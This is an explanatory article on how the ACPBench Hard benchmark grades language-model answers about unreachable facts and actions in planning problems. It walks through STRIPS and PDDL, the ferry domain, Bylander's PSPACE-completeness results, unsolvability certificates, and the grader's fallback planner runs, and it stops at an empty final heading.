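# Grading benchmark answers about unreachability in planning problems

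## Planning tasks, planners and complexity classes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal. The program, called a planner, works from a formal description of the basic facts, the available actions and what each action changes. Researchers now also use these descriptions to test language models. In some questions, the model must name a fact that can never become true or an action that can never be performed. Such an answer is correct only if no sequence of actions, however long, makes the fact true or the action possible.

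*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of open-ended planning questions, includes an example about a ferry that carries one car at a time between two locations, l0 and l1. The ferry is at l0 with car c2 on board, and nineteen other cars are at one location or the other. The model must name an action that can never become possible from this state. The stored answer is `(sail l0 l0)`, which means sailing from l0 to itself. The reply `(sail l1 l1)` would also be correct, because sailing requires two different locations and no action can make l1 different from itself. Since a correct reply can differ from the stored answer, the grader (the program that decides whether an answer is correct) has to determine whether any series of actions could make the proposed action possible. The rules alone settle this for the ferry example, but in other planning problems the grader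 may have to search for such a series.

### The STRIPS formalism

The usual notation comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. The name now refers to the planner's input language. In this formalism, a planning task is a tuple Π = ⟨F, A, s₀, s⋆⟩.

F is a set of propositions (also called atoms), basic facts such as "car c0 is at location l1" that are either true or false. A state s is the subset of F that is true at a given moment. The task starts in the initial state s₀. The goal s⋆ is also a set of propositions, and a goal state is any state that contains all of them.

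A is a finite set of actions. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), the propositions that must be true beforehand; add effects add(a), which it makes true; and delete effects del(a), which it makes false. The action is applicable in s if pre(a) ⊆ s. Performing it then gives the next state

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Applying an action removes its delete effects from the current state, then adds its add effects, and leaves every other proposition unchanged. A proposition that is both a delete effect and an add effect therefore ends up true.

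A plan is a sequence of actions that can be applied in order from s₀ and ends in a goal state. An optimal plan is one of minimal length. A proposition is reachable if it is true in s₀ or in some state that actions can lead to from s₀, and an action is reachable if it is applicable in at least one such state. All of an action's preconditions must be true in the same state, so an action can be unreachable even if each precondition is reachable separately. For example, "car c0 is on the ferry" and "car c2 is on the ferry" are both reachable, but an action that needed both would never be applicable, since the ferry holds only one car.

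### The ferry domain in PDDL

Nobody writes out F and A by hand for a problem of any size. Researchers use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits the description in two. The domain part holds the kinds of object, the kinds of fact and a template for each kind of action. The problem part holds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The ferry domain has three templates:

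| Template | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| board car c at location l | c is at l; the ferry is at l; the ferry is empty | c is on the ferry | c is at l; the ferry is empty |
| debark car c at location l | c is on the ferry; the ferry is at l | c is at l; the ferry is empty | c is on the ferry |
| sail from x to y | x and y are different; the ferry is at x | the ferry is at y | the ferry is at x |

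In planning, grounding means turning a template into concrete actions by having a program fill in the objects in every permitted way. With two locations and twenty cars, there are 40 ways to board, 40 to debark and 4 to sail, for a total of 84 actions. Only the two voyages from a location to itself are unreachable, so the question about the ferry has exactly two correct answers, one of which is missing from the stored list.

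A smaller task from the same benchmark, with two locations and five cars, can be worked by hand. The ferry is at l0 with c2 on board; c0, c1 and c3 are at l0, and c4 is at l1. The goal is to have c0 and c2 at l1 and the other three cars at l0.

The first action, `(sail l0 l1)`, requires that l0 and l1 be different and that the ferry be at l0. Both are true, so the action is applicable. The next-state rule removes "the ferry is at l0" and adds "the ferry is at l1"; c2 stays on board because the action does not mention it. Now `(debark c2 l1)` is applicable. It removes "c2 is on the ferry" and adds "c2 is at l1" and "the ferry is empty". Because the ferry is now empty, `(board c4 l1)` is applicable. It removes "c4 is at l1" and "the ferry is empty" and adds "c4 is on the ferry".

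Five more actions complete the plan: sail back to l0, debark c4, board c0, sail to l1, debark c0. The whole plan has eight actions and is optimal. Three cars have to change sides and the ferry carries one per crossing, so it needs three voyages, and the cars need two boardings and three debarkings in total.

### What a planner does

The simplest planner automates this procedure without guiding the search toward the goal. It starts from s₀, finds every state reachable by one applicable action, then every state one action further on, and records the states it has already seen. If it reaches a goal state, it returns the actions that led there. If it runs out of new states without reaching one, no plan exists. For grading, a planner is complete if it always finds a plan when one exists and otherwise always stops and reports that there is none.

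The five-car task has only 224 reachable states, so such a search finishes at once. With n cars and two locations, the number of reachable states is 2ⁿ(n + 2), because each car on land can be on either side, the ferry can be on either side, and the ferry can be empty or hold any one of the cars. Twenty cars give about 23 million states, and forty give about 46 trillion, although the written description grows by only a few words per car. Practical planners avoid most of this enumeration by estimating which states are closer to the goal and exploring those first. These estimates help most when a plan exists, since the planner can stop as soon as it finds one. To report that there is no plan, the planner has to rule out every remaining possibility, either by visiting the states or by using an argument that covers many of them together.

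A planner can also check whether an action a is reachable. One replaces the goal s⋆ with pre(a) and keeps F, A and s₀. The new task has a plan exactly when a is reachable. For a single proposition P, the new goal is {P}.

### P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem here is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many possible inputs, such as "does this planning task have a plan?", and each input is an instance. Growth is polynomial if it is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually overtakes every polynomial.

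**P** is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Checking a written-out plan is in P. A program applies the actions one by one, checking each action's preconditions against the current state, and then checks whether the goal is true in the final state. This takes time at most proportional to the length of the plan times the number of propositions.

**NP** is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short witness, an object that a program can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, December 2026). Given the 300 names, a program can quickly check all 44,850 pairs, but according to Fortnow, nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than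 trying all the groups.

**coNP** is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short witness. One example is the reverse of Fortnow's question, which asks whether it is true that *no* 300 users are all friends. If the claim is false, 300 names refute it. If it is true, there is no obvious short witness, and a proof might have to deal with every possible group. Nobody knows whether all problems in coNP also have short witnesses for "yes", which would make NP and coNP the same class.

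**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The standard example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. In such a formula, "for every" or "there is" applies to each variable. "For every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true" is true, since y can always be the opposite of x. Swapping the order to "there is a y such that for every x exactly one of them is true" makes it false. A program can evaluate such a formula by trying both values of the first variable, for each of these both values of the second, and so on, erasing its work on a branch once it has the result. With a hundred variables, it needs to store little more than the formula and the hundred current values, but it may have to go through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰.

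Theorists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation of each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. For example, the change of goal described above reduces "is this action reachable?" to "does this task have a plan?" Any method for answering the second question can therefore answer the first, so the second is at least as hard, apart from the time the translation takes.

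A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The best-known NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, where each statement is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets all the conditions. Deciding whether *no* assignment does so is coNP-complete. Evaluating quantified Boolean formulas and deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan are both PSPACE-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem would give one for every problem in PSPACE.

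P lies inside both NP and coNP, because an algorithm that solves the problem itself needs no witness. NP lies inside PSPACE, because a program can try every possible witness in turn, reusing the same memory. coNP does too, because the program can run the same search and reverse the answer. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, because a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many possible contents, and a computation that repeats one of them will loop forever. Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so at least one of the inclusions between them must be strict, but nobody has proved which.

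Whether P equals PSPACE is an open question. Most theorists expect the two to differ. A proof that P ≠ NP would show this, since NP lies inside PSPACE, but P could differ from PSPACE even if P equaled NP, so P ≠ PSPACE is the weaker claim. The closest recent result is in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025), which proves that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can run in memory of order √(t log t). The previous bound, fifty years old, was t/log t. It follows that some problems solvable in memory proportional to n need nearly n² steps on such a machine. Williams describes his result as "a little progress". Separating P from PSPACE would require proving that, for some problem in PSPACE, the number of steps needed exceeds every fixed power of n.

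The computer-checked proofs published in 2026 have not closed the gap either. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials. Fortnow (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026) considers it the field's most important result of the year so far, but says it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

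### Growth in the worst case

All of these classes describe how the time or memory an algorithm needs grows with input size, measured on the worst input of each size. They imply very little about any particular input.

An episode from October 2026 shows how much asymptotic complexity can differ from practical running time. The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) held that 3-SAT with n variables requires at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent as roughly n log log n/√(log n). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm uses brute force on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could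 store an input large enough to benefit.

The gap in the other direction matters more for grading. A problem can be complete for a hard class even though most of the instances people meet are manageable. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools can now often solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, so a proof of NP-completeness, once a reason to give up, is now a reason to try other approaches. Planning is similar. The ferry domain is easy because the ferry can take any car to any location, so a program can answer every question about a single proposition from a fixed rule, without search, even for forty cars and 46 trillion states. Planning is PSPACE-complete because of other tasks, in which the actions interfere with one another so much that no known rule of this kind covers them all.

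## Evidence for reachable and unreachable claims

A plan is enough to show that a proposition is reachable, since a program can execute it and check the result. Failed action sequences can't show that a proposition is unreachable unless they rule out every possible sequence, because a longer one might still succeed. An exhaustive search settles the question, but even for the twenty-car ferry it has to cover millions of states. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a plan is usually short and serves as its own certificate, while a certificate that no plan exists can be exponentially long in the worst case.

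### Bylander's theorem

The standard result on the difficulty of these questions is that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves this by showing that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide the question and that every problem in PSPACE reduces to it.

The memory bound relies on a limit on plan length. A task with n propositions has at most 2ⁿ states. If a plan visits the same state twice, removing the actions between the two visits still leaves a plan, so any solvable task has a plan with fewer than 2ⁿ actions. A program that can guess could search for such a plan by repeatedly guessing an applicable action, computing the next state, forgetting the previous one and adding one to a counter. It answers "yes" if it reaches a goal state and gives up when the counter reaches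 2ⁿ. It stores only one state and one counter at a time, each about n bits long, although the plan it is guessing may be far too long to write down.

Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that if a guessing program can solve a problem in polynomial memory, so can an ordinary program that doesn't guess. Bylander describes the procedure for planning. To decide whether state S₁ leads to state S₂ in at most N actions, the program tries every possible state S₃ as a halfway point. For each one, it checks whether S₁ leads to S₃ in half the number of actions and S₃ leads to S₂ in the other half. It does both checks by the same method, until N is 1 and it only has to look for a single action. If N starts at 2ⁿ, it reaches 1 after n halvings, so the program keeps at most about n levels in memory at once, each storing a few states.

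With twenty propositions, the halving procedure takes less than 2,000 bits of working memory, but the number of questions can reach about 10¹²⁶ for a single goal state because the program repeatedly recomputes answers it has discarded. Ordinary breadth-first search would visit at most 1,048,576 states, but it has to store them. The halving procedure is useful for proving the memory bound but impractical for planning.

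The other half of the proof encodes a computer as a planning task. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned over one square. Its next step depends only on its internal state and the symbol under the head. Bylander uses the proposition in(i, x) for "square i holds symbol x", at(i, q) for "the head is at square i and the machine is in internal state q", and do(i, q, x) for a step in progress. Suppose that in state q, reading x, the machine writes y, moves right and enters state q′. Three actions carry this out:

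| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| begin the step | at(i, q); in(i, x) | do(i, q, x) | at(i, q) |
| write the symbol | do(i, q, x); in(i, x) | in(i, y) | in(i, x) |
| move the head | do(i, q, x); in(i, y) | at(i+1, q′) | do(i, q, x) |

The preconditions force this order, so any plan must carry out the machine's computation. (If y and x are the same symbol, the middle action changes nothing.) When the machine stops in an accepting state, one more action adds the proposition accept, which is the whole goal. The task therefore has a plan exactly when the machine accepts its input.

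The encoding stays small because it describes each square separately. A machine with 1,000 squares, ten internal states and three symbols needs 43,001 propositions and at most 90,000 actions, although the machine and its tape have about 10⁴⁸¹ possible configurations. Every problem in PSPACE has a machine that solves it with a polynomial number of squares, so the translation takes polynomial time.

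Deciding whether there is *no* plan is also PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as deciding whether there is one. The halving procedure always stops with a yes or a no, and swapping the two answers answers the opposite question using the same memory. The same swap works for every problem in PSPACE, so PSPACE is said to be closed under complement. Nobody knows how to do this for NP, because a failed guess shows only that this particular guess was wrong.

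### Reachability of a single proposition

In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel and colleagues write that reachability is PSPACE-hard "for partial states, so we only focus on reachability of a specific fact". A partial state is a set of propositions that must all be true at once, as in a goal. Deciding whether a single proposition is reachable is no easier in the worst case, although the remark suggests that it is.

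We can add one new proposition, g, and one new action to any planning task. The action's preconditions are the whole goal s⋆, its only add effect is g, and it deletes nothing. If the original task has a plan, performing the new action at the end makes g true. If g becomes true, the new action must have been applicable, so all of s⋆ was true just before. In the five-car ferry task, the eight-action plan for the goal would become a nine-action plan for g.

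The proposition g is therefore reachable exactly when the whole goal is, and the construction adds one proposition and one action to the task. Bylander mentions this construction and calls the new proposition a "supergoal". His encoding of Turing machines does not need it, since accept is already a single proposition. The construction also covers questions about actions, because the new action is reachable exactly when the original goal is.

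The remark also conflicts with what the researchers write elsewhere. *ACPBench Hard* states, in explaining its grading, that checking a single proposition is PSPACE-complete. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), the earlier benchmark with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, had already called reachability PSPACE-hard "for a specific fact". There is still a practical reason to use single facts. *ACPBench* also used pairs of facts that are reachable separately but never together, such as an empty ferry and a car on board, and finding such pairs takes an additional method.

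The supergoal construction shows only that single propositions are no easier across STRIPS tasks in general. They can be easier in a particular domain, and the benchmark draws on thirteen existing domains to which nobody adds a supergoal action. In the sliding 15-puzzle, for example, any one tile can reach any square, but half of all complete arrangements are unreachable. Claiming such an advantage requires knowing something about the domain beyond the fact that the question names a single proposition.

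### Plans of exponential length

A plan is a convenient witness only if it is short enough to write down and execute. A binary counter shows how long a plan can get. Each of its n bits has two propositions, "bit i is 0" and "bit i is 1", and every bit starts at 0. Each bit also has one action. The action for bit i requires that bit i be 0 and all lower bits be 1. It sets bit i to 1 and all lower bits to 0, which adds 1 to the binary number.

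With three bits, the states are 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. In each state except the last, the only applicable action is the one for the lowest bit that is still 0, so with n bits, reaching the last value takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions. With n = 20, the task has forty propositions and twenty actions, and its only plan has 1,048,575 steps. Even the single proposition "bit 20 is 1" first becomes true after 524,288 steps. A computer can still check this plan quickly by executing it, but with sixty bits the plan has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ steps, and checking it at a billion steps per second would take more than 36 years.

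Bylander's version of STRIPS also lets an action require that a proposition be false. In that version, the counter needs only n propositions, and its plan has 2ⁿ − 1 actions, the most allowed by his limit of fewer than 2ⁿ.

The counter's last value does have a short witness of another kind, a proof by induction that takes a few lines. Suppose the lowest k bits can run from all zeros to all ones. One more action then sets bit k + 1 and clears them, after which they can run through their values again. The counter therefore reaches its last value for every n. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs, is similar. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, note that a program can compute the length of the puzzle's shortest plan in polynomial time but needs exponential time to write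 the plan out. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, point out that exponentially long plans do not by themselves put a problem outside NP, since there may be other short certificates. Ruling those out requires more than a lower bound on plan length.

### Short certificates and NP = PSPACE

Suppose someone invents a certificate format in which every true claim of unreachability, for any planning task, has a certificate whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the task. Suppose also that a program can check these certificates in polynomial time and never accepts one for a false claim.

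If every unreachable planning task had a short certificate that could be checked in polynomial time, unreachability would be in NP. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to unreachability, so a "yes" instance of any such problem could be translated into a planning task, and the certificate for that task would be a short witness for the instance. All of PSPACE would then lie inside NP, and since NP lies inside PSPACE, the two classes would be equal.

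Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but equality would have consequences that few theorists expect. For instance, every problem in coNP would have short witnesses, so there would be a short way to verify that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, if that is true. If the classes do differ, then for any certificate format, no polynomial bounds the certificate lengths on all tasks. (Wang and Abdulaziz speak of exponential length, which is slightly stronger than this argument proves.) A certificate of exponential length always exists, namely a list of states that contains s₀, contains no state in which the proposition is true, and has no action leading out of it.

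Reachability is also PSPACE-complete, so a format that gave every reachable proposition a short witness would likewise imply NP = PSPACE. Neither kind of claim therefore has an advantage in the worst case. The two kinds differ when plans are short. In the ferry domain with two locations, five actions are enough to make any reachable proposition true, however many cars there are. In any collection of tasks with a polynomial limit on plan length, reachability is in NP and unreachability is in coNP.

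Many individual claims of unreachability also have very short proofs. For `(sail l1 l1)`, one pass through the add effects shows that none of them supplies the missing precondition. Proving that two cars are never on the ferry together takes slightly more work. Exactly one of the propositions "the ferry is empty", "c0 is on the ferry", "c1 is on the ferry" and so on is true at the start, and one can check that each action keeps it that way. If NP and PSPACE differ, the argument about them rules out only a format that provides short proofs for every task.

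It also applies only to written certificates. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) recalls the theorem that PSPACE = IP, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. In such a proof, a checker with limited time asks random questions of a prover with unlimited computing power. A prover could convince the checker in this way that a task has no plan, and the chance of the checker accepting a false claim can be made arbitrarily small. Because the questions cannot be predicted, a text written in advance cannot replace the prover. The prover may also need an enormous amount of computation to answer them.

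### Restrictions that make planning easier

Bylander also examined which restrictions on the actions make the question easier. The table summarizes his results. A negative precondition requires a proposition to be false, and each added or deleted proposition counts as one effect.

| Restriction on every action | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| at most two preconditions, none negative, and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
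| one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| one precondition | PSPACE-complete |
| no delete effects | NP-complete |
| no delete effects and no negative preconditions | polynomial |
| one effect and no negative preconditions | polynomial |
| one precondition, with a fixed limit on the number of goal propositions | polynomial |
| no preconditions | polynomial |

Without delete effects, a proposition that has become true stays true. Each useful action makes at least one new proposition true, so with n propositions a shortest plan has at most n actions and is a short witness that the goal is reachable. Finding such a plan can still be hard, because making one proposition true may permanently block an action that needs it to be false. Bylander uses this to encode 3-SAT. Each variable has one action that selects "true" and another that selects "false", and each requires that the other selection has not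 been made. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once a selection satisfies it, and the goal is to mark every clause.

If a planning task has no delete effects and no negative preconditions, applying one action never makes another inapplicable. A program can therefore apply every action it can until no new propositions become true, and any proposition that is still false is unreachable. For tasks that do have delete effects, planners use this case as an approximation called delete relaxation.

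Planning with actions that have one effect and no negative preconditions is easy for a related reason. Bylander shows that any such plan can be reordered so that all the additions come before all the deletions. If the question is whether one proposition can become true, a program can therefore ignore the deletions. He applies the result to the blocks world, a standard domain about rearranging stacks of blocks, where one can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up.

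The restriction to single facts in *ACPBench Hard* would make the problem easier if each action had at most one precondition. Each action that could produce a given proposition would then depend on at most one earlier condition. A program working backward would have only 2n conditions to consider, because each of the n propositions is either true or false. For goals of unlimited size, the problem remains PSPACE-complete even under this limit. The supergoal construction cannot reduce such goals to single facts here, because its new action needs several preconditions. The ferry domain exceeds the limit, since boarding has three preconditions. It also meets none of the other restrictions in the table that lower the complexity, yet it is easy, so the table does not cover all manageable tasks.

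Bylander conjectured that planning with one effect and a fixed number of preconditions per action would be easier than PSPACE-complete. Edelkamp and colleagues recount that Jonsson and colleagues refuted this in 2014 by proving that two preconditions, positive or negative, are enough for PSPACE-completeness. With one precondition and one effect, the problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows whether it is in NP.

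Edelkamp and colleagues used a program that solves logical formulas to find the maximum length of a shortest plan in this last case. With five propositions, the maximum is 29 actions, compared with 31 for a counter that runs through every state. With six, it is 39 compared with 63, which took about two weeks to compute on one processor core. With seven, they found a problem whose shortest plan has 50 actions but could not prove that 50 is the maximum. If the maximum grows only polynomially, plans are short witnesses and the problem is NP-complete. The values so far fit that conjecture, but they are too few to be strong evidence about large n.

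### PDDL templates as part of the input

The results so far apply to tasks that list all their propositions and actions. Grounding a PDDL description can make it much larger, since a template with k parameters and d objects can produce dᵏ actions. For example, a template with ten parameters and ten objects can produce ten billion actions. The ferry templates have two parameters each, so the number of actions stays modest.

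Erol and colleagues showed that the complexity depends on whether the templates are part of the input. If they are, the number of parameters can grow with the size of the description. A single state may then be exponentially large, and a shortest plan may have doubly exponential length, as in 2 to the power 2ⁿ. If the templates are fixed in advance and only the objects, initial state and goal vary, grounding increases the size only polynomially.

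| Actions | All actions listed | Templates part of the input | Templates fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| no restriction | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | in PSPACE, and complete for some domains |
| no delete effects | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | in NP, and complete for some domains |
| no delete effects, no negative preconditions | polynomial | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |

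EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable in exponential memory, and NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP for witnesses of exponential length. *ACPBench Hard* uses thirteen fixed domains, so the last column applies to it. The middle column would apply to a grader that had to accept any domain file.

When the templates are part of the input, the argument about certificates no longer depends on an open question, because EXPSPACE is provably strictly larger than PSPACE, and therefore than NP. In this setting, no format can provide short certificates for every unreachable proposition, or for every reachable one.

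Erol and colleagues also consider languages with function symbols, which construct new objects from existing ones, as "the successor of x" does with numbers. There are then infinitely many objects. A program that tries longer and longer action sequences will eventually find a plan if one exists, but no program can recognize every problem that has no plan. The tasks in *ACPBench Hard* have finitely many objects, so a complete planner would always finish given enough time and memory.

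## How ACPBench Hard grades open-ended answers

*ACPBench Hard* builds on *ACPBench*, whose yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions can be graded without a planner. In a ferry question that Kokel and colleagues give as an example from the earlier benchmark, the ferry is at l0 with car c3 on board, and the model must choose which of four descriptions can come true. Three are impossible because one treats a location as a car, another puts car c8 on land and on board at once, and the third sends the ferry to a car. Option D, which puts both the ferry and c3 at l1, can be reached in two actions. The grader only compares the model's letter with the stored one, without checking which options are reachable.

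A working planner has to choose from the whole set of actions rather than a shortlist, so ACPBench Hard uses open-ended versions of the questions. If a reachability question only required a reachable proposition, a model could name anything that is already true. The model must therefore name a proposition that can never become true, and the grader has to check that it is unreachable.

### From question to parsed answer

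The benchmark has eight types of question and thirteen domains, with ten questions for each combination, or 1,040 in all. According to IBM, eleven of the domains are classical planning domains. The other two are ALFWorld, which concerns household chores, and Swap, which is new. A separate development set has 40 examples of each question type.

To make each question, a program runs a planner on a PDDL problem to find several plans, picks a plan or a state along one of them, and fills in English templates. It saves the English text, the answers and, where grading needs it, the PDDL description with the chosen state as the initial state. In the main experiments, the model receives only the English text, preceded by two solved examples from outside the test set, one from the grid domain and one from logistics. The grader uses the stored answers and the PDDL.

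The model replies in free text, so a parser extracts the answer before it is graded. The parser keeps the first expression of the expected form, such as an action name in parentheses or the word "None", and discards the rest. Kokel and colleagues acknowledge that it may pick up the wrong part of a reply that contains several answers. For example, a model that mentions `(sail l0 l1)` only to rule it out, and then settles on `(sail l1 l1)`, could be scored on the first action. The published settings also stop the model's output at the first blank line or after 1,000 tokens (4,000 for two of the models), so a long discussion may be cut off before it reaches the answer.

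### Grading costs by question type

The grader scores every answer 1 or 0. The table lists the time complexity that Kokel and colleagues report for grading each type, where n is the number of propositions in the planning task, m is the number of actions and k is the length of the plan in the question. O(n) means the time is at most proportional to n, and O(1) means it does not grow with the size of the task.

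| Question type | What the model must give | How the grader checks it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | all actions applicable now | compares with the full stored list | O(m) |
| Progression | everything an action makes true and false | compares with two stored lists | O(n) |
| Validation | the position of the first inapplicable action in a sequence | compares two numbers | O(1) |
| Justification | a shortened version of a given plan | executes the shortened plan | O(kn) |
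| Reachability | a proposition that can never become true | stored answers, then a planner | PSPACE-complete |
| Action reachability | an action that can never become applicable | stored answers, then a planner | PSPACE-complete |
| Landmarks | a proposition that every plan must make true | stored answers, then a planner | PSPACE-complete |
| Next action | an action that brings the goal one step closer | stored answers, then an optimal planner | PSPACE-complete |

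The first three types have a single correct answer, which fits in the file. For applicability, ACPBench Hard leaves out states with more than 100 applicable actions, so the comparison takes constant time. In eleven of the domains, no question has more than ten applicable actions, but one ALFWorld question has 99, and a model that lists only 98 of them scores 0.

Validation answers take the least work to grade, but they depend on whether the count starts from zero or one. In the printed ferry example, the fifth of twelve actions tries to board car c2, which is already on the ferry. The stored answer is 4, so the count starts from zero. A model that finds the right action but counts from one replies 5 and scores 0. The question does not say where to start, so the model has to infer this from the instructions and the solved examples. OpenAI's o1-preview was off by exactly one in 86% of the validation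 questions it got wrong. Some of its answers were too high and others too low, so the counting convention cannot explain all of these errors.

A justification question can have several correct answers, but the grader can check any of them by executing it. The printed example is a thirteen-action plan for ferrying two cars from l0 to l1, with several unnecessary trips and a car that boards and debarks again at the end. The question asks the model to remove one action or two consecutive ones, but the grader accepts any plan that results from removing actions from the original without reordering the rest. A model that cut six actions and left the seven necessary ones would still score 1. An equally short plan that moves the cars in the opposite order would score 0, because it is not a subsequence of the original.

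### Branches of the reachability grader

For each reachability question, the file holds a set N of propositions that the researchers know are unreachable. N may not include every unreachable proposition. The grader goes through the following cases.

| Model's answer | Stored set N | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | empty | 1 |
| None | not empty | 0 |
| a proposition P | contains P | 1 |
| a proposition P | empty | 0 |
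| a proposition P | not empty, but without P | 0 if a plan for P exists, 1 if not |

Only the last case needs a planner. The grader builds a new planning task

Π′ = ⟨F, A, s₀, {P}⟩,

in which P replaces the original goal, and starts a planner on it. This is a fallback run, a planner run that happens during grading because the given answer is not among the stored ones. A plan for Π′ shows that P can become true, so the answer is wrong. If no plan exists, the answer is correct.

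The two cases with an empty set depend on how the researchers chose their questions. An empty N has to mean that every proposition is reachable, not just that nobody found an unreachable one. The researchers therefore kept a state only if they knew at least one unreachable proposition or knew that there were none. If they had kept a doubtful state with an empty N, the grader would give 1 to "None" and 0 to any correct proposition, without running the planner that could reveal the mistake.

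In the printed reachability example, the set of unreachable propositions is empty. The example is a ferry task with two locations and five cars, and the question covers four kinds of proposition: the ferry is at a location, a car is at a location, the ferry is empty, and a car is on the ferry. All 18 of these propositions are reachable, so "None" is correct. The PDDL file contains a fifth kind, `not-eq`, which states that two objects are different. `(not-eq l0 l0)` can never become true, but a model that gives this answer scores 0. The score is defensible because `not-eq` is not among the kinds listed in the question, but "every proposition is reachable" is true only of the listed kinds.

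The stored set contains only correct answers, so whenever N is not empty, every wrong proposition leads to a fallback run, however obvious the mistake. For example, if a model names a proposition that is true in the current state, the grader still passes it to the planner under the published rules, and the planner returns a plan with no actions.

### Branches for actions

Action reachability works the same way, with a set U of actions known to be unreachable. "None" scores 1 if U is empty and 0 otherwise. An action a scores 1 if it is in U and 0 if U is empty. In the remaining case the grader builds

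Π′ = ⟨F, A, s₀, pre(a)⟩

and runs a planner. The goal is now the whole set of preconditions. The grader does not need to add the action itself to the end of the plan. Once the preconditions hold, the question is settled.

These rules cover only replies that name an action of the task. `(sail c0 l1)` is not one, because c0 is a car and sailing takes two locations. Arguably, an action that does not exist can never become applicable, and the multiple-choice questions in *ACPBench* use such combinations as impossible options. Kokel and colleagues specify that an invalid proposition scores 0 on landmark questions, but they give no corresponding rule for the two types of reachability question.

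### The ferry question with twenty cars

The printed example for actions is the twenty-car ferry question, in which the ferry is at l0 with c2 on board. Of its 84 actions, only `(sail l0 l0)` and `(sail l1 l1)` are unreachable, and the stored set U contains only `(sail l0 l0)`.

"None" scores 0, since U is not empty, and `(sail l0 l0)` scores 1 by lookup. Each of the other 83 actions leads to a fallback run. Suppose the model answers `(debark c0 l1)`. The new goal is to have c0 on the ferry and the ferry at l1. A planner can reach this goal by debarking c2, boarding c0 and sailing to l1, so the action is reachable and the answer scores 0. All 82 wrong actions score 0 this way, each with a plan of at most five steps.

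Suppose the model answers `(sail l1 l1)`. The reply is not "None", and U is not empty and does not contain the action. The grader therefore uses the preconditions of sailing from l1 to l1, `(not-eq l1 l1)` and `(at-ferry l1)`, as the goal of the new task.

The ferry can reach l1 in one action, so whether a plan exists depends on whether `(not-eq l1 l1)` can be true. The only `not-eq` propositions in the initial state are `(not-eq l0 l1)` and `(not-eq l1 l0)`, and no action adds another. So no plan exists, and the answer scores 1.

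Planners commonly discover this before they start searching, by computing what would be reachable if actions never made anything false. This is the delete relaxation from the previous section, and in the ferry question it takes three rounds:

| Round | New propositions | True so far |
|---|---|---|
| start | 19 cars on land, c2 on board, the ferry at l0, two `not-eq` propositions | 23 |
| 1 | c2 at l0; the ferry is empty; the ferry at l1 | 26 |
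| 2 | each of the other 19 cars on board; c2 at l1 | 46 |
| 3 | each of the other 19 cars at its other location | 65 |

A fourth round adds no propositions, and `(not-eq l1 l1)` is not among the 65. Since ignoring deletions can only make more propositions reachable, this proposition is also unreachable in the real task. A planner that searched without this step would have to visit all 23 million reachable states before it could report that there is no plan.

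Some impossible actions are harder to rule out. Several models gave stacking a block on itself as an impossible action in their answers to questions about the blocks world. In the usual description of that domain, stacking block b on itself requires that the hand be holding b and that the top of b be clear. Each condition is reachable separately, but picking up b makes "b is clear" false. The delete relaxation ignores that effect, so it treats both preconditions as true and the action as possible. To rule the action out, a planner needs a further argument, such as that no action makes both preconditions true at the same time, or it has to search through the states.

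### The landmark test

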